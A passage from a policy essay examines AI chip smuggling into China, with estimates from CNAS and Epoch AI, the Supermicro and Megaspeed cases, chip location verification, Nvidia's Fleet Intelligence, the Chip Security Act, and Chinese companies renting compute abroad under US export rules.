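A regulator can monitor rented chips at the data center that rents them out, but must first find chips that have been sold to their user. Nvidia long maintained that its most advanced chips were not reaching China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing them, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nobody has a count of the smuggled chips, and published estimates have very wide ranges.

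### How many chips reach China illegally?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The report simulated two routes. The first was assumed to have 38 to 150 resellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. In the second, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy tens of thousands of chips openly and pass on a large part of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the first route mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

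The estimate depends mostly on how much each reseller sells. At the middle of both ranges, about 75 resellers each selling 130 chips a month would sell 117,000 a year. If each sold only 17 a month, about the average in news reports, the total would be about 15,000. That average could be too high because reporters are more likely to hear about big orders, or too low because the most professional smugglers may escape their notice. Grunewald and Fist therefore give a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

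Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) approaches the question from both ends. One half of its model starts with chips that went missing outside China, according to indictments and news investigations. It reduces the total for allegations that may be false and raises it for cases that nobody has noticed. The other half estimates how many chips dealers inside China sell. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China at the time. Epoch AI also compared its yearly figures with earlier ones:

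| Year | Source | Median number of chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

The medians are close, but the estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI reused their assumptions about the number of sellers. The half of Epoch AI's model that relies on missing chips is a better check, with a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. But it depends on a guess about how much diversion is discovered. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

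So tens of thousands of chips a year is close to a safe minimum, and hundreds of thousands is quite possible. Even the high estimates are small compared with the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, but they are large compared with what China can get legally, which is why people who care about export controls worry about these chips.

### Prosecutions and trade records

The largest criminal case involves Supermicro's dummy servers. US prosecutors accuse a Supermicro cofounder of leading a scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of real servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that the cofounder has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of the servers to China, although other passages imply that most of them went there.

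Other cases are much smaller. A plea deal in one indicates that about 1,800 H100s reached China. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 and charged them with fraud over $390 million worth of servers. In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Most of these allegations have yet to be proved in court.

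C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data and Chinese government records for evidence of smuggling. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

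These numbers are tiny compared with the estimates. At about $31,000 per H100, $13.4 million would buy about 430 chips. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and it says the true volume is almost certainly higher. Its study is good evidence that small shipments get through on several routes, but it can't show their total volume.

### BIS's staff and the volume of trade

BIS has very few people to look for these chips. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. One of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, across all controlled products and countries. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the smugglers in three reported cases made $140 million in profit that year.

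These officers watch a very large trade. In its 2025 fiscal year, Nvidia billed almost $24 billion of sales to addresses in Singapore, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says it follows export laws 'to the letter'*. Nvidia says that many of these customers are subsidiaries of American companies and that the products went to places such as the United States and Taiwan. An officer in the region would therefore have less than $24 billion worth of chips to inspect, but would have to work out which chips stayed, and billing addresses don't show that.

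Grunewald and Fist suggest that BIS require a report from anyone who transfers more than 100 controlled AI chips within three months in a deal involving a foreign place or company. The report would list the serial numbers, the new owner and the new address, and would be due by the end of the following month. BIS could do this under its existing powers and without a bigger budget. They also want Congress to pay whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines and to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to the $313 million that the White House requested for 2026.

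A register like this would help most with honest sellers. The record would end at the first owner who didn't report a sale, and BIS would still have to notice the gap and send someone to check. Resellers could also stay under 100 chips. That matters more for the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues than for export controls, because the agreement would require governments to track groups of more than 16 chips.

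### Are small buyers the main problem?

Epoch AI lists twelve cases of chips allegedly going missing or going to China, involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 of these and a company called Megaspeed for up to 111,000. The other ten cases, one involving a college student with six chips, make up about a tenth of the total.

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. It imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS. The hardware included at least 136,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it cataloged the machines at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, or they may have been somewhere else when Nvidia counted. Epoch AI models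 the number diverted as anywhere from none to all of them.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it complies with US export controls and has hired a US law firm to review its compliance and count its chips, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has announced no charges. Singapore is also investigating.

Nvidia's account of Megaspeed has changed. Before the Senate hearing, Huang said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At the hearing, he said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. He also said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that chips reach China through "our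 customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

A limit on sales to small buyers would not have stopped Megaspeed, which was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It might not have stopped the company in the Supermicro case either, since that company ordered billions of dollars' worth of servers. According to the indictment, it had nowhere to put most of them. A rule requiring sellers to deliver only to officially approved data centers would have exposed the problem before delivery, whatever the size of the order.

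The known cases may exaggerate the role of large buyers, because prosecutors and journalists are more likely to notice a $2 billion diversion than a $200,000 one. The Chinese market also has dozens of dealers who sell a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time. Some of them may be reselling chips from the large diversions in smaller lots, in which case their small sales are consistent with large buyers being the source. The evidence does not support treating small buyers as the main source of smuggled chips.

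The Megaspeed case also complicates the other half of Barnett's recommendation, promoting cloud access. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20% chance that cloud companies were a major smuggling route in 2024. But if governments made it easier for cloud companies to get chips than for anyone else, smugglers would have more reason to set up cloud companies. Keeping chips with cloud companies is safer only if someone regularly checks that the companies still have them.

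Megaspeed is large enough that checking its chips should be easy. If 50,000 of its 136,000 chips were missing, an inspector who picked ten serial numbers at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The buildings should also be easy to find. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another provider, and outsiders can start to recognize a data center at about 10 megawatts. But the inspector would need a list of the chips and the right to see all of them, and Nvidia says it could not always get into the buildings.

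### How a chip's reply limits where it can be

Grunewald and Fist want chips to help verify their own location. Sales could continue, but the owner of a controlled chip would have to prove from time to time that the chip was not in China or another prohibited country. This is the main alternative to limiting sales, because small buyers could keep their chips wherever the license allowed.

The chip proves roughly where it is by sending a timed reply to a trusted server, signed with its built-in key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometers from the server. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the true distance is usually below 100 × *t* kilometers.

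Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip is then within 1,500 kilometers, so it isn't in China, because even the island of Hainan, in the country's far south, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light.

Only a fast reply is therefore conclusive. A slow one could come from a chip in China or from one elsewhere whose honest owner has a congested network. Someone then has to investigate or repeat the test with a closer server. The test is also harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so even a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule China out, and ordinary network equipment can take up much of that time. Grunewald and Fist therefore recommend placing trusted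 servers in key locations.

They argue that a firmware update could add the feature to existing chips (firmware is the basic software that controls the hardware). Owners would confirm their chips' location within a month of shipment and regularly afterwards. If a batch stopped responding, the seller would know which chips were missing and who had bought them. That could deter buyers who want to order again, even if nobody recovered the missing chips.

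A circle with a radius of 1,500 kilometers is good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to help an inspector find a building. 100 chips in an unknown warehouse in Kuala Lumpur would pass this test every time, yet they would still be an untracked cluster for the purposes of Barnett or Scher and colleagues. Using several servers around the chip would narrow the area, but delays in ordinary networks vary too much to identify a street address. The owner would have to declare the address, and someone would have to visit to confirm it.

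### What Nvidia's software collects

Nvidia already has a product that can do some of this. NVIDIA (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as a service for companies that run large numbers of its chips. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. These include power use, temperature, how busy each chip and its memory are, hardware errors, and installed software versions. The service also keeps an inventory of the chips in all of a customer's data centers. Nvidia has published the program's source code so customers can check what it does.

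Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed a way to estimate a chip's location from such readings and from network delays. Nvidia later required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to new chips. Elsewhere its use remained voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from everyone who installed it.

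The wider requirement for neoclouds dates from November 30, 2026, the day before Huang was due to testify to House committees. It applies to every neocloud outside the United States, and Nvidia said it would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

Nvidia's announcement left out most of the details that determine how well this will work. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would determine a chip's location during an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalty for neoclouds that refuse. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to them.

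Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. If all were H100s, they would be about 0.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. If all were Blackwells, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, or 1.2%. The total sold has grown a lot since then, so the real share is lower. Megaspeed alone imported more chips than Nvidia said the service covered.

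The share should rise quickly once neoclouds comply, but the requirement leaves out most of the world's chips. It does not apply to hyperscalers, American neoclouds, or universities and businesses that buy chips for their own use. It therefore covers few of the small buyers Barnett is concerned about, though it does cover companies like Megaspeed.

### Silent chips and slow officials

Fleet Intelligence is more limited on older chips. According to TecnoAndroid, it works on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older A100, which appears in several of the smuggling cases, isn't on the list. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin support the cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. H100 owners can still report where their chips are, but an auditor has less reason to believe them.

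A more basic difficulty is that the program runs on the owner's server, so smugglers won't install it and anyone who receives the chips can remove it. The software lets honest owners prove that they still have their chips, but it doesn't reveal where a stolen chip has gone. Officials can then concentrate on the owners who can't provide that proof, which is useful if honest owners are a large majority and nearly all of them take part.

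Even a perfectly accurate location report would not identify who is using a chip, as the INF Tech and Tencent rentals show. Fleet Intelligence may eventually reveal more about how chips are used than its announced purpose suggests, because its readings of power, temperature and memory overlap with those Rahman and Tajdari used to recognize training. But Nvidia has not said it will use the readings this way, and owners could still falsify them.

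Someone then has to act on the information, and this may be the greatest weakness. The US government suspected Megaspeed long before restricting it. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June its agents inspected a Megaspeed site with the Singapore police and interviewed an executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until November 23, 2026, as *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports.

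That is 17 months after the inspection. Meanwhile, other American companies could still sell to Megaspeed without the license the blacklist now requires. The departments say the Justice Department had taken over the case as a criminal investigation, and prosecutors sometimes have reasons not to alert a suspect. Senator Maria Cantwell nevertheless accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly ten days before the listing. Location software would have given officials earlier and better evidence, but it's hard to see how that would have made them act faster.

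### Security, privacy and feasibility

Chip companies have objected to tracking on security grounds. In August 2025, Nvidia argued against building backdoors or "kill switches", which let an outsider disable a chip, because hackers could find and use them, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). This objection to remote shutdown is serious, since a single flaw could disable a whole data center, but it is much weaker against a chip that only answers a timed message. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, says that checking location requires no kill switch, backdoor or change to the hardware.

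The two are still related, because a buyer in another country may not believe that the feature only tracks location. Foreign customers have reason to worry about any program that reports to an American company at the American government's request. Nvidia has published the source code, which partly addresses this worry because customers can check what the program sends. They still can't see what Nvidia or BIS does with the data afterwards.

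How much privacy customers lose depends on the design. In Grunewald and Fist's version, the owner decides when to answer, and the chip designer learns only roughly where the chip is. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how busy each chip is from moment to moment. Nvidia could probably tell from these readings when a neocloud was short of customers or when a customer had started a big training run. A neocloud may reasonably not want its main supplier to know that. A narrow location check would be enough for export control and would reveal much less, so privacy is a better argument against Nvidia's product than against tracking in general.

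Industry and safety groups disagree about whether location verification is feasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls it a proven technology that can work at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, has called the mechanisms that Congress is considering "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia's announcement weakens the industry's case, since a company can hardly require its customers to use something that can't work. But the 100,000 chips covered so far mostly belong to customers who chose to install the software, so they show that it runs on many machines but not whether it would expose an owner trying to fake a chip's location.

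The Townhall article, by a former member of Congress, also makes an economic argument. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. The article warns that American AI chip makers could lose business in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

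The satellite example is a fair warning about strict licensing. Huawei's growth is weaker evidence against tracking because it happened in China, where American law already bans the best American chips and, as Epoch AI notes, the Chinese government has restricted imports of weaker ones. Whether a buyer in Brazil or Malaysia would choose a slower chip to avoid reporting the chip's location probably depends on how much slower the alternative is and how much the software reveals.

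### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025. The original bill would have required location verification on restricted AI chips within six months. It would also have required exporters to tell BIS if a chip's location checks stopped showing that it was outside the countries of concern.

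The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the committee's version directed Commerce to require location verification and to study further safeguards against theft and misuse. It also required chipmakers to pass on credible information about diversion. By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defense bill, along with two others on exports to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

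As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not yet law but is likely to become law as part of the annual defense bill. On December 3, just before Huang's public hearing, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final bill, Eastland reported for Bloomberg on December 4. Eastland expected the bill's text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

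Eastland describes the final version as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The "or" could matter a great deal, because a timed reply from a trusted server is evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's word, while an inventory could be little more than a list the owner keeps. Commerce will have to decide which is good enough, and whether something like Fleet Intelligence already qualifies.

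The requirement also covers only chips that leave the United States. That makes sense for a law about exports to China, but it leaves out most of the world's AI compute, including any unrecorded cluster in an American warehouse.

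## Should users who may not buy chips be allowed to rent them?

Most of the chips that Chinese companies use abroad would probably pass a location check, because they are still where the seller sent them. ChinaTalk reports that 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants is in three data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. That concentration makes the hardware very easy to track. But the companies using it are not allowed to buy the same chips themselves. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned every application without acting on it, while both companies continued to rent in the region.

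The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China is renting the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, out of a total supply of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute forecast that rentals would reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out in October 2026, a month before a US rule placed restrictions on large rentals to Chinese companies.

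### The documented rentals

| Renter | Chips | Place | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwells | Jakarta | Not reported |
| Tencent, from Datasection | About 15,000 Blackwells | Osaka and Sydney | $1.2 billion |
| ByteDance, from Aolani Cloud | 36,000 B200s (planned) | Malaysia | $2.5 billion in hardware |
| Tencent, from Oracle | About 100,000, type unknown | Southeast Asia | $7 billion (canceled) |

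INF Tech's chips fill 32 server racks run by an Indonesian company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Tan notes that these are enough chips to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. Tan is right about the frontier, but the comparison makes the rental sound smaller than it is. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the cluster could do about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40% utilization. At that rate, it could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about two weeks, though a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 14 years.

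ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* reports that Tencent's $1.2 billion deal consists of two contracts with Datasection, a Japanese marketing analytics company that became a neocloud. One, for $406 million, covers a site near Osaka with 5,000 B200s. The other, for about $800 million, covers newer B300s in Sydney, though people often describe the whole deal as 15,000 B200s in Japan. Datasection has not confirmed who the customer is.

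ByteDance's plan dates from March 2026. Aolani Cloud had been renting H100s to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, but it owned only about $100 million worth of hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. It is unclear who was paying for an expansion 25 times that size. Alibaba's rentals are the least documented. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that both companies partly trained their main models, Qwen and Doubao, in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, but gives no number of chips.

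News reports described these rentals as legal at the time. Nvidia said the rules deliberately let companies build and run clouds outside the restricted countries, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. BIS now says a 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The companies had good reason to think otherwise, because BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

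### Has anyone withdrawn access?

The main argument for allowing rentals is that they preserve leverage, because a renter's access can be ended but a sale can't be undone. Jacobs reports that DeepSeek bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the latest bans, which let it keep training inside China while its competitors moved abroad.

For years there was little evidence that Washington would use this leverage. BIS could have attached conditions about renting to its chip export licenses, but Tan notes that it historically did not. The Commerce Department also shelved draft rules on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

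One reason for the United States to hold back is that China can retaliate. When the United States extended export controls to more Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, and both sides then backed down. In November 2026 President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. So the objection that the United States might never use its power over renters was reasonable.

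Oracle canceled its lease with Tencent after US officials raised concerns about it, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). The cancellation came five weeks after the first press report of the deal and required no new law. But Oracle is an American company with a lot to lose from a dispute with the US government, and it is not clear that Tencent had started using the chips. ByteDance and Alibaba kept their large leases with American providers, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026).

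The November rule goes much further, but it has not yet cut off every existing customer. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, and that BIS will decide case by case. The clearest sign of lost business so far is that Datasection cut its annual revenue forecast by 89%. 何 reports that a big Chinese customer had pulled its orders, but Datasection blamed delays to data centers and other projects.

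A delay like this weakens the claim that access can end at any moment. A cluster of the size ByteDance planned in Malaysia could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, nearly three times the threshold at which Heim and Egan wanted identity checks. Renters can also anticipate restrictions. On November 12, four days before BIS released the rule, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad because they expected new limits.

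Still, losing access would hurt developers that rely on rented chips. Moonshot, a Beijing developer that trains mostly on rented chips abroad, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses them all, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The newspaper's source said that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Washington would not have comparable leverage over Moonshot if the company had bought the chips in 2025 and installed them in Beijing.

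Tan reports an argument that the United States can cut off rentals only once, and should wait to do so until Chinese AI becomes more threatening. Supporters of restrictions answer that closing the rental route gives Washington bargaining power, because Chinese companies would then value its chip licenses more. Case-by-case permission preserves some of both kinds of leverage, since BIS can approve some rentals and threaten to withdraw approval later. But the threat works only if Chinese companies believe it, and before November 2026 they had little reason to.

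The provider also has to cooperate, which can mean giving up a customer that many providers in Asia can't easily do without. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. Datasection's contracts let it withdraw if US rules change, and it once predicted that replacing a customer would interrupt business for about a week at worst. Since then, spare capacity has appeared across the region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. A provider that would struggle to replace its customer will look for reasons to keep it.

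### What could governments see?

Another argument for renting is that it may let the host government learn what its rivals are building. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. A Chinese company training a model in Virginia would therefore run a considerable risk of revealing its work to the US government.

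Washington seems to have had little information about data centers in other countries. In August 2026, BIS's enforcement staff were only starting to list the countries where Chinese companies rent chips, Stanciuc reports. The review followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored almost as high as the best American models. A White House official then accused Moonshot of using banned chips through an unnamed party in Thailand. Officials may have known about that rental beforehand, but they did not stop it before Moonshot finished the model.

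US intelligence agencies may have known more than BIS did. In April, ChinaTalk named remote access as one of the two biggest uncertainties in its estimate of China's compute and said it hoped the government had a better secret figure. If the government did, it is odd that BIS began with a list of countries.

The countries that host the data centers don't seem to have known much more. Malaysia's trade minister announced only in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia would learn from this where chips are and how heavily they are used, but not what a tenant is training. Japan has the added difficulty that Tencent reportedly rented from Datasection through a Tokyo intermediary.

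The intelligence argument supports renting in the United States, and perhaps in close allies that share information, much more than it supports renting in general. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) proposes roughly this, with American providers checking customers and the government able to exclude China. The November rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects that to change. Tan thinks it makes sense to restrict data centers inside and outside the country at the same time, because Chinese companies might otherwise switch to American ones, but anyone who accepts the intelligence argument would consider that switch an improvement.

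### Do rentals keep China dependent?

Supporters of renting also argue that companies with access to Nvidia's chips have less reason to pay for the development of Chinese ones. The reaction to the November rule fits this argument. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may now move up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and services to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes.

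But China's chip industry grew fast while rentals were freely available. Huawei made an estimated 805,000 AI chips in 2025, according to AI Frontiers, and should make 1.6 million in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Much of the push to use Chinese chips comes from the Chinese government, regardless of what is convenient for Tencent. Washington approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, but Beijing held up the orders for months. By August 2026, ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Around the time of the Oracle deal, officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, visited the company to ask it to support Chinese chips.

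The extra money also can't quickly buy many more chips. Chinese suppliers expected to deliver up to 3.5 million in 2026, about a million of them made overseas, while demand was well over 5 million. The same November rule makes that overseas production harder. The Straits Times reports that Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment will probably slow, which suggests that domestic chips are not a ready substitute.

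Rentals have therefore probably reduced Chinese companies' spending on domestic chips without changing the government's plans much. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the gap with American models would widen in the near term, while China could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. ChinaTalk has modeled the near-term effect and estimates that every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's supply of frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Nobody has a similar estimate of how much sooner China would become self-sufficient.

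### What the renter keeps

The first argument against rentals is that a model trained on rented chips is as good as one trained on chips the developer owns. Renting is enough for training, though Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield systems may need chips on hand. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed recent models on Blackwells. Chinese companies can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them, so the finding doesn't show how much rentals contributed.

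A model trained on rented chips can also be used after the rental ends. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models, and AI Frontiers reports that Qwen became the world's most popular family of open models in September 2025. Even if every provider in Southeast Asia cut Alibaba off, the copies that other people have downloaded would keep working.

This objection is strong but incomplete, because a developer still needs chips to serve a model to millions of users. Moonshot, for example, has discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwells in Europe to run its models. Models also go out of date within months, so a government trying to stay ahead of China can tolerate a rival keeping last year's model. The objection is stronger if the worry is that one particular model could cause a catastrophe, because its developer would only need to keep that one model.

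### Selective checks or a general ban

In 2023 Heim and Egan recommended refusing large amounts of compute only to specific organizations of concern, such as those on the Entity List. Other Chinese customers could rent it after an identity check. The United States would extend the restrictions if tests of new American models revealed serious dangers. Heim and Egan reasoned that American companies would reach each generation of models first, so the US government would see the danger before China had a comparable model, and it could then quickly end access.

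This scheme would mostly have allowed the documented rentals. Neither INF Tech nor ByteDance was on the Entity List when Tom's Hardware reported on their rentals. INF Tech's cluster would have needed about 17 months to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for a check. ByteDance's planned cluster would have reached it in about a month, and ByteDance would then have given its name and continued renting.

Heim and Egan's plan also depends on how fast the government can react. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones. BIS began its review of overseas rentals around the start of August 2026, and existing operators have until mid-February 2027 to get permission. The time from the start of the review to that deadline is about as long as the American lead. The government could move faster if the rule were already written, but it would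 still need to know which data centers to contact.

A general ban removes the need to decide which Chinese companies are dangerous, but providers still have to check customers' identities to find out whether their ultimate owners are Chinese. Tan notes that American providers could avoid these checks only by refusing all foreign customers, which would cost them a great deal of business. Heim and Egan worry that customers would move to less regulated countries. This is less of a concern under the November rule, which covers data centers anywhere outside the United States, so Moonshot can't escape it just by renting in Europe.

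For export control, the evidence from 2026 supports restricting large rentals in third countries, because Chinese developers were using them for frontier work and U.S. officials were slow to notice. The selective approach remains more attractive inside the United States, where officials could monitor the customer and shut off the chips.

Banning rentals could also make smuggling more profitable. A rack of B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, before the rule. Tom's Hardware reports that when Nvidia cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half, more Chinese groups turned to leasing instead of alternatives such as smuggling. If leasing is banned, some of that demand may return to smuggling, and chips in unknown locations could replace those that were in three known buildings in Johor.

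### If the aim is to restrain every developer

This last risk matters most to people like Barnett and Scher and colleagues, who want governments to be able to limit AI development everywhere. The renter's nationality matters little to them, because a limit on training would apply to OpenAI in Texas as much as to ByteDance in Malaysia. The limit would be easier to enforce on either company if it rented chips in a monitored data center than if it owned chips somewhere else. A ban on Chinese renters doesn't limit the largest American training runs. It also gives Chinese developers more reason to rely on chips made in China, which foreigners could inspect only if Beijing agreed.

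Rentals would also need different conditions. The provider would have to be able to stop a forbidden training run before it finished, because cutting off the customer afterward can't undo a finished model. The data centers in Johor are easy to find, but that alone doesn't meet this standard.

Some people who want to slow AI down also support tighter controls on China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that democracies can slow their own development only as much as their lead allows. On this view, restricting Chinese rentals would widen the lead and give democracies more room to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that nobody in Washington seemed able to say how large a lead would be enough, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States already has about 16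 times as much compute for training AI as China.

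## How have US rules treated chip sales and cloud access?

Until November 2026, US export rules treated selling AI chips differently from renting them out. Shipping H100s to a company in Beijing required a license from BIS. As far as the industry understood the law, letting the same company use H100s in Kuala Lumpur over the internet generally didn't, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was a service, not an export.

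### Why a rental was not an export

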